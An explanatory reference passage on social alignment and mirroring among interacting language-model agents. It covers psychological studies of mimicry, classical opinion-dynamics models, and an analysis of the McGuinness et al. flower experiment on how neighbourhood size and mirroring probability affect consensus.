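# Social alignment and mirroring in populations of interacting language models

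## What social alignment, mirroring and opinion change mean

Social alignment is the state in which members of a group share a perspective or goal, and also the process of reaching it. Psychologists have long studied it in people, who pick up each other's gestures, phrases and beliefs. Researchers now also study it in large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. They run many models side by side and let them exchange views repeatedly. Such a population may come to share one opinion, split into camps, or stay roughly as it was.

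Social alignment is independent of what AI research usually means by "alignment", which is getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values. Language models that persuade one another to recommend the same dangerous dose of a drug are socially aligned but badly aligned with human values. Harmless and honest models may still disagree about which flower is the prettiest. *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models* (McGuinness, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the social sense, taken from psychology, and makes imitation an adjustable setting in a population of models.

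### Where an agent's opinion is

A language model consists of a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and talking to the model does not change them. Given a text, the model computes the probability of each possible next word, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of the same model given the same text therefore compute the same probabilities, and their answers differ only because of the random picks.

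Here, an agent is a language model run with its own prompt, memory or database, so it can answer differently from other copies of the same model. If the weights stay fixed, an agent can "change its mind" only because the text given to the model has changed. That text includes the prompt, which may assign the agent a view, and the record of the conversation, which grows with every message. Some agents also have a database, and a program adds relevant sentences from it to the text before each answer. The agents of McGuinness and colleagues differ only in their databases.

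An opinion can also be a number stored outside the model. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) gives each agent a score from 0 (strong disagreement with a statement) to 6 (strong agreement). Two agents debate, and the one whose turn it is accepts, rejects or ignores the other's argument. A program then moves that agent's score one step towards the other's if it accepted, one step away if it rejected, and not at all if it ignored the argument. A person who rejects an argument may keep the same opinion, but here rejection always moves the two scores further apart, unless the agent's score is already at the end of the scale. That rule could account for some of any polarisation seen in a set-up like this.

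When a language model is asked about a topic with no assigned view and no partner, it tends to give a particular opinion, called its default stance. Every agent built on that model has the same default stance because they all share the same trained weights. Human groups have nothing quite so uniform. Because agents share this stance, they can agree without having influenced each other.

### Imitation between people

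In psychology, mirroring first meant bodily mimicry. *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) tested whether people copy strangers without meaning to. In the first experiment, each student described magazine photographs with two partners in turn, both of whom secretly worked for the experimenters. One partner kept rubbing their face, and the other kept shaking a foot. Only one of them smiled. A camera filmed only the student, so the judges who later counted the student's gestures could not know what the partner had been doing.

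The 35 students in the final sample smiled 1.03 times a minute beside the smiling partner and 0.36 times beside the neutral one. They also rubbed their faces more beside the face-rubbing partner and shook their feet more beside the foot-shaking one, though the foot-shaking result just missed statistical significance (p = .06). The judges' counts of face-rubbing agreed only moderately (average correlation .50), so the smiling result is the most reliable of the three. When the experimenters asked afterwards what had stood out about the partners, no student mentioned the rubbing or the shaking.

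The second experiment reversed the roles. For 15 minutes, the partner either copied the student's posture and movements or, in the control group, sat in a relaxed, neutral way. The 37 students whose partner mimicked them rated the partner's likability at 6.62 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.91 among the 35 students in the control group. They also found the conversation smoother (6.76 compared with 6.02). These differences are modest, and the experiment did not test whether mimicry changes anyone's opinion.

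Hasson and Frith (2016), in *Mirroring and beyond*, extend the idea from gestures to words and meanings. They describe alignment as "essentially a form of imitation" and find it in flocks of birds, in speakers who take on each other's pace and vocabulary, and in conventions such as driving on the left. But they think imitation covers only part of what happens when people interact. They use the wider term coupling for cases where one person's behaviour depends in some regular way on the other's, whether or not the two look alike. Footballers in one team, for example, are coupled while making quite different movements. Keeping time together also involves more than copying. In a tapping experiment they discuss, each partner adjusted towards the other's most recent timing, so the one who had been slightly fast slowed down while the one who had been slightly slow sped up.

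They also compare three pairs of musicians. In the first pair, each player follows a metronome and cannot hear the other. In the second, one player follows the metronome and the other follows the first player. In the third, the players listen to each other. All three pairs will play in time, so someone who measured only how well the players kept together could not tell the arrangements apart. The comparison applies directly to language models, because copies of one model can behave alike due to their shared weights, just as the first pair keeps time by following a metronome.

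Gallotti, Fairhurst and Frith (2017), in *Alignment in social interactions*, argue that an interaction is social because the participants listen to each other. In their account, minds align by degrees, over time, as people exchange information about one another. This needs no common goal, so the account suits agents with no joint task. Froese and Zapata-Fonseca (2017), in *Commentary: Alignment in social interactions*, agree that mutual exchange produces alignment but object that this is a weak requirement, since two grandfather clocks can synchronise their pendulums through sound.

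Their main evidence comes from a game in which two people, in separate places, each move a marker along an invisible line. They feel a touch when their marker meets a fixed object, the other person's marker, or a "shadow" that copies the other marker's movements but doesn't respond to anything. The task is to click when they meet the other person. Most clicks came while the two players were responding to each other, yet a player was just as likely to click after touching the shadow as after touching the real marker. The pair succeeded because mutual contact is more stable than contact with a shadow, even though neither player could reliably tell the two apart. Alignment can therefore be a property of a pair without either member knowing much about the other, and the same may be true when a population of language models agrees.

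People do not copy indiscriminately, either. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *Deciding When to Align*, treat copying as a decision in which a person detects a gap between self and other and corrects for some fraction of it. The fraction is larger when the other person seems reliable and smaller when one is sure of one's own judgement. The model synthesises earlier behavioural and brain-imaging studies, and they present it as a proposal that still needs testing. Part of its motivation is that copying can go wrong. Hasson and Frith give the example of investors who choose between two stocks one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. Following the majority is reasonable if the others had information of their own. Once everybody follows, the choices no longer carry independent information, and early mistakes spread to later investors.

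### Adopting a view and repeating it back

Mirroring an opinion can mean adopting it or only repeating it, and the difference affects what happens to a group. Suppose agent A thinks roses are the prettiest flower and agent B prefers tulips. If B adopts A's view, both now prefer roses. If B only repeats A's view back to A, B still prefers tulips, but A has heard "roses" once more and missed a chance to learn that anyone prefers tulips.

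Adopting another agent's opinion removes differences between agents, while repeating it back to that agent preserves them, because the encounter could otherwise have spread a different opinion. In the flower experiment of McGuinness and colleagues, "mirroring" means only repeating back, though readers used to the everyday meaning will probably take it to mean adoption.

In Chartrand and Bargh's first experiment, the student copied a partner, so the student's own behaviour changed. In the second, the partner copied the student, and the student's feelings towards the partner changed. Hasson and Frith note that people also often restate what they have just heard in different words to check that they have understood it. The original speaker can then tell whether the message was understood, which is much harder to judge from an exact echo.

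### Four rules of opinion change

Before language models existed, mathematicians and physicists wrote down simple rules for how opinions move through a group. These rules are useful for comparison because each one specifies exactly what information an agent receives and how the agent uses it. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the full range of them. Here, $x_i(t)$ denotes the opinion of agent $i$ after $t$ rounds, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement with some statement) to 1 (complete agreement).

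**The voter model.** At each step one agent, picked at random, copies one randomly chosen neighbour $j$, meaning an agent whose opinion it can see:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_j(t)$$

This is pure adoption, with no compromise or memory. A finite, connected group always ends in agreement, because once everyone holds the same opinion there is no other opinion to copy. Which opinion wins is random. If there are two opinions and every agent can see every other agent, an opinion that starts with 30% of the agents wins in 30% of runs.

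**The DeGroot model.** Each agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions around it, usually including its own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much agent $i$ trusts agent $j$. Agents reach consensus if influence can travel, directly or through others, from any agent to any other, and if each agent gives some weight to its own opinion. Starnini and colleagues give only the first condition, but without the second, two agents who put all their weight on each other would swap opinions forever. Several groups have since compared DeGroot's predictions with what language models do.

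**Bounded confidence.** In the version by Hegselmann and Krause, an agent averages only the opinions that lie close enough to its own. Let $I_i(t)$ be the set of agents, $i$ itself included, whose opinions differ from $x_i(t)$ by at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Then

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t)$$

where $|I_i(t)|$ is the number of agents in the set. A related model by Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues lets agents meet in random pairs, and the two move towards each other only if they are within the threshold.

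**The Friedkin–Johnsen model.** Agents average, but each remains tied to the opinion it started with. In the form that appears in *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025), with the symbol $\lambda_i$ for agent $i$'s susceptibility to the others,

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

This is DeGroot's rule again when $\lambda_i = 1$ for every agent. An agent with $\lambda_i = 0$ never changes its opinion and is called a committed agent.

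### Three agents at 0, 0.5 and 1

In this example, three agents can all see each other and start at 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the three averaging rules, each agent includes itself in its average and gives everyone included equal weight.

| Rule | After one round | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeGroot | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.4 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
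| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, weight 0.6 on the group | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 |

In the DeGroot model, agents who weight all opinions equally agree after one round, because they all compute the same average. Agreement takes longer if agents give their own opinions more weight. With a weight of 0.5 on its own opinion and 0.25 on each of the two others, the agent at 0 moves to 0.375 and then to about 0.469. Each round reduces its distance from 0.5 to a quarter of what it was.

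With a threshold of 0.4, each agent's nearest neighbour is out of range at a distance of 0.5, so each agent averages only its own opinion and never changes it. With a threshold of 0.5, the middle agent is in range of the other two, so the agent at 0 moves to 0.25 and the agent at 1 moves to 0.75. Those two are now 0.5 apart, which puts all three agents in range of each other, and the second round brings them all to 0.5. (If the rule said "less than" the threshold instead of "at most", the agents would not move at a threshold of 0.5 either.) A small change in the threshold turns permanent disagreement into full agreement. Large groups show the same kind of jump. Starnini and colleagues report that the critical threshold in very large populations is about 0.2 if the average number of contacts grows without limit, and 0.5 if it stays constant.

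In the Friedkin–Johnsen case, the group average stays at 0.5. The first agent computes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the second 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the third 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The next round gives the same numbers, so the agents have moved closer together but will get no closer.

The voter model is missing from the table because its path is random. After the first copy, two agents always share one opinion and the third holds another. Each later step has a one-in-three chance of producing agreement, so agreement takes four steps on average, counting the first. The agents are equally likely to end up agreeing on any of the three starting opinions.

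The same three-agent example shows how repeating an opinion back affects the time to agreement. Suppose that with probability $p$ the chosen neighbour repeats the copying agent's opinion back to it instead of giving its own. That encounter changes nothing, so the average time to agreement becomes $4/(1-p)$ steps, which is 8 when $p = 0.5$ and 40 when $p = 0.9$. This kind of mirroring delays agreement but prevents it only when $p = 1$, in which case the three agents keep their three opinions permanently.

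The delay depends on the assumption that hearing one's own opinion has no effect, which holds for the voter model, DeGroot and bounded confidence. Under Friedkin–Johnsen, an agent that hears only its own opinion moves back towards its initial one. If it started at 0 and now stands at 0.3, it moves to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. Starnini and colleagues describe directional updating, in which any message in favour of a statement makes the listener more favourable, even if it only repeats the listener's own opinion. An agent at 0.7 that hears 0.7 might move to 0.8. Echoes then push agents towards the extremes as well as keeping them apart. A language-model agent whose database slowly fills with its own sentences could behave in any of these ways, and only an experiment can show which.

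### Consensus, polarisation and persistence

Consensus means that all or nearly all agents hold the same opinion, like the three agents at 0.5. How close a population is to consensus depends on the measure. Starnini and colleagues compare a population split 85% to 15% between two opposite poles with one in which 80% are neutral and 10% are at each pole. The first has the larger majority, but the second has the smaller average distance between opinions.

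Polarisation means that opinions gather in two opposed camps. None of the runs in the table produces it, but a small change would. If the middle agent starts at 0.7 instead of 0.5, with a threshold of 0.4, it is within range of the agent at 1 but not the agent at 0. The middle agent and the agent at 1 then settle at 0.85, while the agent at 0 never moves. Cau and colleagues use the term fragmentation when more than two separate clusters form.

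Persistence means that agents keep their differing opinions despite repeated interaction. The group with threshold 0.4 shows full persistence, with opinions that stay at 0, 0.5 and 1. Persistence is partial in the Friedkin–Johnsen group, whose opinions moved closer together before settling at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

Measures of spread do not separate these states well. A common one is the standard deviation of the opinions, scaled so that 0 is full agreement and 1 is two equal camps at opposite ends. By this measure, the evenly spaced group at 0, 0.5 and 1 is slightly more polarised (0.82) than the two-camp group at 0, 0.85 and 0.85 (0.80). So when an experiment reports that agents "polarised", readers need to know whether it checked for camps or only measured spread.

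An end state also does not show how the agents reached it. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an agent's anchor, the opinion it keeps being pulled back to, need not be its own first opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) separates the two, so the anchor can come from the media or another outside source. A language model's default stance is a plausible anchor, and all copies of the model share it. If the anchor is 0.8 for each of the three agents and the weight on the group is still 0.6, they agree at 0.62 after one round, then move together through 0.69 towards 0.8. If the weight on the group is zero, they all move to 0.8 in one round. Both groups reach consensus, but the second does so without any social influence. The final opinion can still reveal an anchor, because copying and averaging alone cannot move a group outside the range of its starting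 opinions. Three agents who begin at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with a shared anchor at 0.8 will still finish at 0.8.

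## Thirty agents choosing the prettiest flower

McGuinness and colleagues first posted the flower experiment in December 2024 and revised it in February 2025. All 30 agents run on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Today's models are far more capable, but the task is simple, since an agent only has to name a flower and praise it. Most of what happened afterwards depended on which agents heard from which.

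### One step of the experiment

McGuinness and colleagues asked ChatGPT to "describe the beauty of various flowers" and gave each agent a random selection of the resulting sentences as its database. An agent whose database contains many sentences about tulips will tend to praise tulips.

Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models*, restate the procedure and compare it with a simpler simulation. Their group includes three of the four people who ran the flower experiment. In their account, each of the 80 steps goes like this:

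1. Every agent describes the flower it finds prettiest. A program extracts the flower's name, and the agents that name the same flower form a silo.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers, converts each full answer into a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A program computes the distance between every two agents' lists, $D_{ij} = \lVert X_i - X_j \rVert$, where $X_i$ is the list for agent $i$. The result is a table of 30 rows and 30 columns.
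4. Each agent gets a partner. With probability $p$, the mirroring probability, the agent hears its own answer back. Otherwise the program picks a partner at random from the $k$ agents whose answers are closest to its own.
5. The sentence the agent hears goes into its database, and an older sentence drops out.

(In step 5, the formula that Wang and colleagues print adds the agent's own answer even when it has a real partner. That must be a slip, because no opinion could then spread.)

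The experimenters therefore control two parameters. The number $k$ sets how many other agents an agent can hear from. With $k = 29$ it can hear from anyone, and with $k = 3$ only from the three agents whose answers are most like its own. The probability $p$ sets how likely it is at each step to hear only from itself. Over 80 steps, an agent hears another agent's answer about 64 times if $p = 0.2$ and about 16 times if $p = 0.8$.

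Suppose an agent's database has three sentences about roses and two about tulips, and the agent names roses. In a mirrored step, the database gains a fourth sentence about roses. Wang and colleagues mention two rules for what to discard, one based on order of arrival and one that drops the sentence least similar to the new one. The similarity rule removes a tulip sentence, leaving four about roses and one about tulips. The agent is now a little less likely to name tulips, though it has learned nothing about the other 29 agents.

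If the step is not mirrored and the partner prefers lilies, a sentence about lilies is stored instead. At the next step, the program may retrieve that sentence, and the agent may then name lilies. A flower choice can spread from one agent to another only through this kind of exchange.

### Stability and entropy

McGuinness and colleagues follow a population with two measures. Stability is the share of agents that name the same flower as they did one step earlier. With $s_i^{(t)}$ for the flower that agent $i$ names at step $t$,

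$$S^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left\{s_i^{(t)} = s_i^{(t-1)}\right\}$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two flowers match and 0 if they differ. (Wang and colleagues print this formula with "not equal" in place of "equal", which would count the agents that moved. But they call silos stable when $S = 1$, so they must mean the version given here.)

Entropy measures how evenly the agents are spread over the flowers. If $q_f$ is the share of agents that name flower $f$, then

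$$H = -\sum_f q_f \ln q_f$$

Entropy is 0 when all agents name one flower. It reaches its maximum, $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$, when 30 agents name 30 different flowers.

In a hypothetical group of ten agents, five name roses, three tulips and two lilies, which gives an entropy of 1.03. At the next step, one rose agent switches to tulips and one tulip agent switches to roses. Stability is 0.8 because two of the ten agents changed their choice, but entropy stays the same because each flower's share is unchanged. One step later, both lily agents switch to roses. Stability is again 0.8, but entropy falls to 0.61 because no agent names lilies any more. Stability alone therefore can't show whether agents are swapping choices or converging.

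Both measures use one answer per agent per step. Wang and colleagues point out that this answer can vary widely when a database contains conflicting sentences, or when the sentences conflict with a preference the model acquired in training. An agent with equal support for roses and tulips might name each half the time. A population of such agents would have a stability of about 0.5 even if no agent influenced another. Some of the switching in the flower experiment may come from this variation, and asking each agent the same question several times per step would show how much.

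### Four patterns

The populations show a few patterns. The first two rows of this table use the definitions of Wang and colleagues, who apply them over a chosen range of steps.

| Pattern | Flowers named | Switching between flowers | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable silos | Two or more, number constant | None | Constant |
| Unstable silos | Two or more, number constant | Some agents switch | Moves up and down |
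| Decaying silos | Number still falling | Some agents switch | Falling overall |
| Single silo | One | None | 0 |

A single silo is consensus, while stable silos are a case of persistence, since the agents keep exchanging answers without changing the flowers they name. In unstable silos, the same flowers keep being named, but individual agents switch between them. Wang and colleagues regard a population with decaying silos as not yet settled, and expect it to end up in another pattern if the run continues.

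The run with $p = 0.4$ and $k = 29$ is an example of an unstable population. The 30 agents had narrowed their choices to two flowers by about step 22, and both remained in use until the end. Agents kept switching between them, and neither silo steadily grew at the other's expense.

### What k and p did

McGuinness and colleagues ran each combination of $k$ and $p$ from eight different starts. Without mirroring, the number of silos fell as $k$ rose, so agents that could hear from more of the population ended up naming fewer different flowers. More mirroring exaggerated the effects of $k$ and made the populations take longer to settle into any lasting pattern.

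The value of $k$ also affected how stable the silos were. *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar contrast among 25 small models trained on one another's answers. The models kept moving between clusters under open communication but stayed in the same cluster when each could question only its nearest neighbour.

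McGuinness and colleagues conclude from the flower runs that a population with global communication will probably have several unstable groups whatever the value of $p$, and that $p$ strongly affects how splintered and unstable those groups are. If so, very wide communication keeps a population divided, which would be surprising because the voter model always brings a connected group to agreement.

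McGuinness and colleagues' own longer run is evidence against the reading. They continued the run with $p = 0.2$ and $k = 29$ to step 160. At step 80, when they classified all the other runs, this population still had several unstable silos, but from somewhere between steps 105 and 110 it had only one. They acknowledge that the classification depends on when one stops, and they recommend following populations for longer.

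Eight starts is also a small sample. If a fifth of the populations at some setting were still divided at step 80, a sample of eight would include none of them about one time in six. The large differences between settings are probably real, but small ones could be due to chance.

### Why small neighbourhoods freeze

A simple approximation, which is this reference's own and not part of the experiment, explains the effect of $k$. It assumes that agents who name the same flower always sound more alike than agents who name different ones.

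A silo with more than $k$ members freezes. Each member's $k$ nearest neighbours are all in its own silo, so every partner the program can pick names the same flower. A silo with $k$ members or fewer stays open. If $k = 3$ and three agents prefer lilies, each of them has two lily agents and one outsider as neighbours, so it has a one-in-three chance of hearing about another flower in every unmirrored step.

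A frozen silo needs at least $k+1$ members, so a population of $n$ agents can have at most $n/(k+1)$ of them, rounded down. With 30 agents, that allows seven frozen silos at $k = 3$, two at $k = 14$ and one at $k = 15$. At $k = 29$ a silo would need all 30 agents to freeze, so nothing freezes before consensus. A real population will often have fewer silos than the limit, because some grow well past the minimum size.

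Ceragioli, Frasca and Rossi (2020) found the same threshold in a model where agents average opinions instead of copying them. In *Modeling limited attention in opinion dynamics by topological interactions*, each agent moves towards its $k$ nearest neighbours on a line of opinions. Any cluster of at least $k+1$ agents with the same opinion stays where it is. They prove that a group of $n$ agents reaches consensus if $n \le 2k+1$, which for 30 agents means $k \ge 15$. In their simulations with $k = 3$, seven agents reach consensus but 30 end in separate clusters.

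A new agent with a different opinion also cannot move their clusters, because it is never among the $k$ nearest neighbours of a cluster's members. Under bounded confidence, where an agent listens to everyone within a fixed distance, a newcomer halfway between two clusters can pull them together. Limiting how many others an agent listens to can therefore make a division harder to undo than limiting how different those others may be.

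Language-model agents will not freeze this completely. The flower experiment measures distances between whole answers, so two agents that praise different flowers in similar words may count as neighbours. An agent that has named roses for 20 steps may still have an old tulip sentence in its database, and the model's random word choices can always produce an unexpected flower.

Wang and colleagues study this kind of leak in their simpler simulation. They replace each language model with a Gaussian mixture, a set of weighted bell curves. Each curve represents a topic, such as a flower, and its weight is how strongly the agent favours that topic. To speak, an agent picks a curve according to the weights and draws a number from it. Its database is a list of such numbers. When it receives a new number, it replaces the most distant one in the list and adjusts its weights to fit.

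For a version with two topics, at −1 and 1, there is a proven lower limit on the chance that two camps survive. The limit applies when both camps have more than $k$ members and every agent is already strongly committed to its topic. It depends on $\sigma$, the width of the bell curves, which determines how often an agent in one camp says something closer to the other camp's topic. With 30 agents and about 1,000 updates, roughly 34 per agent, the camps survive with a probability of at least 99.9% if $\sigma = 0.1$. For $\sigma = 0.2$ the guaranteed probability is only about three in a million, though the actual probability may be much higher. No camp is guaranteed to last forever, because a bell curve occasionally produces an extreme number, and enough of those in a row can move any agent.

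They also prove that the two-topic population will, with certainty, "polarise" at some point if every agent can hear from every other. They count a population as polarised when each agent is strongly committed to one of the two topics, even if all agents favour the same one, so the theorem does not imply that two opposed camps will form.

### How long agreement takes when everyone can hear everyone

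At $k = 29$ the population has no frozen silos, and the number of agents naming each flower drifts at random. Suppose an agent always adopts the exact flower it hears. If 15 agents name roses and 15 name tulips, the average number naming roses at the next step is again 15, but the actual number will usually be a few higher or lower. Nothing pulls it back towards 15, and nothing favours the larger silo beyond its share of the population. The number keeps changing until all 30 agents name the same flower.

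This kind of drift looks much like the unstable silos in the experiment. With $p = 0.4$ and an even split, about 31% of the agents would switch flowers at each step, and the size of each silo would typically change by two or three agents. Agents would keep jumping between the two flowers with no trend, as in the run that was down to two flowers by step 22. If the split was even at that point, exact copying would take another 50 steps on average to reach agreement, so it isn't surprising that both flowers were still there at the end.

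Following opinions backwards in time gives an estimate of the average time to agreement. This estimate is also this reference's own approximation, and it assumes exact copying, $k = n-1$, and agents that all update at the same moment, as they do in the experiment.

Pick two agents and ask where each got its flower one step ago. An agent that was mirrored got it from itself. Any other agent got it from one of the rest, chosen at random. The two trails lead to the same agent in either of these cases:

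- One agent was mirrored and the other copied it. For a large group this has a probability of about $2p(1-p)/n$.
- Both copied, and they happened to copy the same third agent. This has a probability of about $(1-p)^2/n$.

Together,

$$\frac{2p(1-p) + (1-p)^2}{n} = \frac{1-p^2}{n}$$

so two trails take about $n/(1-p^2)$ steps to meet. Once they have met, the two agents' flowers have a common source and must be the same.

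Agreement is certain once the trails of all $n$ agents have merged into one. When $j$ separate trails remain, they form $j(j-1)/2$ pairs, and any of those pairs might meet next. The wait for the next merger is therefore shorter than the wait for one particular pair by that factor. Adding up the waits from $j = n$ down to $j = 2$ gives

$$\frac{n}{1-p^2}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\frac{2}{j(j-1)} = \frac{n}{1-p^2}\cdot 2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) \approx \frac{2n}{1-p^2}$$

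Published results on the voter model support the steps of this argument. *Coalescing Random Walks and Voting on Connected Graphs* (Cooper, Elsässer and colleagues, 2012) studies agents that each start with a different opinion and all copy at the same moment. The time they take to reach a single opinion has the same distribution as the time all the backward trails take to merge. The paper also cites an earlier result by the same researchers that this time is about $2n(r-1)/(r-2)$ in random networks where every agent has $r$ contacts. As $r$ grows, this approaches $2n$, which is the estimate above with $p = 0$. *Meeting, coalescence and consensus time on random directed graphs* (Avena, Capannoli and colleagues, 2023) describes the factor of 2 between the time for two trails to meet and the time for all of them to merge as a general property of large networks in which trails mix quickly.

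The same approximation gives these figures for 30 agents. The last column is the share of runs that would still have more than one flower at step 80.

| Mirroring probability $p$ | Average steps to one flower | Still divided at step 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | about 20% |
| 0.2 | 62 | about 20% |
| 0.4 | 71 | about 30% |
| 0.6 | 94 | about 50% |
| 0.8 | 167 | about 85% |
| 1 | never | 100% |

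Occasional mirroring hardly delays agreement. In the three-agent example of the previous section, where one agent updated at a time, mirroring multiplied the time to agreement by $1/(1-p)$. Here the factor is $1/(1-p^2)$, which is much closer to 1 when $p$ is small. When all agents update together, two agents that both copy often fail to match, and an agent that keeps its choice is just as easy to match. Frequent mirroring does delay agreement, and at $p = 0.8$ the average time to agreement is twice the length of the experiment.

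The figures assume 30 different flowers at the start, and agreement comes sooner with fewer. Avena and colleagues quote a formula for two opinions that implies a factor of about 1.39 instead of 2 if the opinions start evenly split. That gives 43 steps at $p = 0.2$ and 116 at $p = 0.8$, and 116 is still well beyond step 80.

Real agents also don't copy exactly. One new sentence among several in a database may not change the answer, which would slow agreement. Agreement would be faster if the model already favoured one flower. The long run at $p = 0.2$ took between 105 and 110 steps, compared with an estimated average of 62. Under exact copying, about one run in ten would last that long, so the run was slow but not very unusual. McGuinness and colleagues may also have chosen it as an example because it was still divided at step 80.

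### Lasting division or unfinished convergence

If the estimate is roughly right, we would expect a population on its way to consensus to still have many silos at step 80 when $k$ and $p$ are high. By then, each agent at $p = 0.8$ has heard from another agent only 16 times.

Wang and colleagues ran their simulation 50 times with $p = 0.2$, $k = 29$ and ten numbers in each database, and all 50 runs had collapsed to a single silo by step 200. They conclude that the language-model populations kept two silos at $k = 29$ probably because the runs were too short. They also found that some simulated populations at $p = 0.7$ were still decaying when the run ended, and they expect those to settle with more steps.

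Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to positive feedback, in which more agents choose partners from a silo as it grows, and it absorbs the others. That may happen, but the collapse does not require it. Exact copying has no such feedback, since a flower's average share stays constant, and it would still leave fewer than one run in a hundred divided at step 200. Counting how often the larger of two silos takes over would test for feedback. Under pure drift, a flower chosen by 20 of the 30 agents takes over two times in three, and feedback would make this more frequent.

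Their simulation is only a rough substitute for language models. At $p = 0.4$, it took about 75 steps to reach two silos, compared with about 22 for the language models, and its agents switched sides more slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a new sentence directly affects a language model's next answer, while a new number only slightly changes a mixture's weights. The evidence that language models also end up in one silo comes from far fewer than 50 runs, at a low mirroring probability. It therefore doesn't rule out that something other than slow copying keeps agents apart at $p = 0.8$. Several 500-step runs at that setting would do much to settle the question.

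The freezing argument suggests another reason why very wide communication might look divisive at step 80. At $k = 15$, a silo that reaches 16 members freezes and can no longer lose anyone. The other 14 agents each have at most 13 companions in their own silo, so at least two of their 15 neighbours are outsiders, and they keep hearing about the large silo's flower until they join it. At $k = 29$, a silo of 16 can shrink at the next step, and even one of 25 might still lose. A population with medium reach could therefore agree sooner than one in which every agent hears all the others, although both agree in the end. An experimenter who stopped both at step 80 could conclude that the widest communication divides the agents.

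The evidence suggests that at $k = 29$, for any $p$ below 1, the agents had not finished converging. Lasting division is much more plausible at small $k$, where several silos can become permanent.

### Imitation or a shared favourite flower

The agents' shared default stance could also produce agreement, if the model leans towards roses whatever is in the database.

A shared favourite cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of silos depends on $k$. Changing $k$ changes only which agents can communicate with each other, not the model or any favourite it has. A shared favourite also would not by itself explain why several different flowers persist at small $k$, since it would push every agent toward the same one.

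A shared favourite could still decide which flower wins and make agreement come sooner. Under exact copying at $k = 29$, a flower that starts with six of the 30 agents should win a fifth of the runs. If roses won nearly every time, however many agents started with them, the model's own preference would be the likely cause. ChatGPT also wrote all the starting sentences, so its favourites may have made one flower more common from the start. A fair test would have to count each flower's share at step 0.

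The case $p = 1$ would make a good control, because every agent hears only itself, so no opinion can pass between agents. If the agents still drifted towards the same flower, imitation could not be the reason.

### What an experiment about flowers can bear

McGuinness and colleagues list several limits of their study. Thirty agents are enough for fairly complicated group behaviour but few compared with a human community. The researchers judged most populations at step 80. In each run $p$ and $k$ stay fixed, while people change how widely they talk and how readily they echo others. Each agent's memory is a short list of sentences. Agents never misunderstand an exchange, and they forget only through the replacement rule. The researchers suggest distorting the messages slightly to imitate miscommunication, and giving agents a richer memory.

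They also compare their populations with echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views like their own. The comparison works best for small $k$. Ceragioli and colleagues note that social media platforms select posts for each user largely based on similarity between users, which resembles a program that picks partners from the nearest neighbours. The flower experiment supports the claim that such selection is enough to keep groups apart, because no agent dislikes the others' flowers or gains anything by keeping its own.

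The experiment gives much less support to claims about how real echo chambers arise. The program assigns the partners, whereas people partly choose whom to follow and whom to avoid. Nobody's identity or income depends on a favourite flower, and no fact could prove a preference for tulips wrong. Opinions about vaccines or elections differ in all these respects, and agents might defend them instead of adopting whatever they last heard.

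The experiment can also be compared to opinion polling. The long run shows that an accurate poll can soon be out of date, since the same 30 agents had several favourites at step 80 and only one 30 steps later. But polls of people also go wrong because they reach the wrong sample or because respondents hide what they think. Neither can happen here, because the experimenters question every agent at every step, and an agent that echoes its partner hides its favourite flower only from that partner.

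## Measuring whether agents share a perspective

An opinion on vaccines or taxes is harder to score than a favourite flower, because it rarely comes down to one word and two agents may agree on one question and differ on the next. Researchers also often cannot look inside a model, since many companies only let users send text and read the reply. Helm, Duderstadt, Park and Priebe introduced a measure in their 2024 study of 25 small models that needs only each agent's answers to a shared list of questions. An agent's position relative to the others is its perspective, and the map of all the positions is the perspective space.

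### From answers to a map

Bridgeford and Helm (2026), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, build the map in five steps:

1. Every agent answers the same $M$ questions, each of them $R$ times, because a model's answers vary.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of $p$ numbers.
3. A program averages the $R$ lists for each question. Agent $n$ now has a table $\bar{X}_n$ with $M$ rows, one per question, and $p$ columns.
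4. The program computes the distance between every two agents' tables, $D_{nn'} = \lVert \bar{X}_n - \bar{X}_{n'} \rVert_F$. This is the square root of the sum of all squared differences between matching entries.
5. Multidimensional scaling gives each agent a point $z_n$ in a space of few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the distances between tables as closely as possible. It looks for the points that minimise $\sum_{n,n'} (\lVert z_n - z_{n'} \rVert - D_{nn'})^2$.

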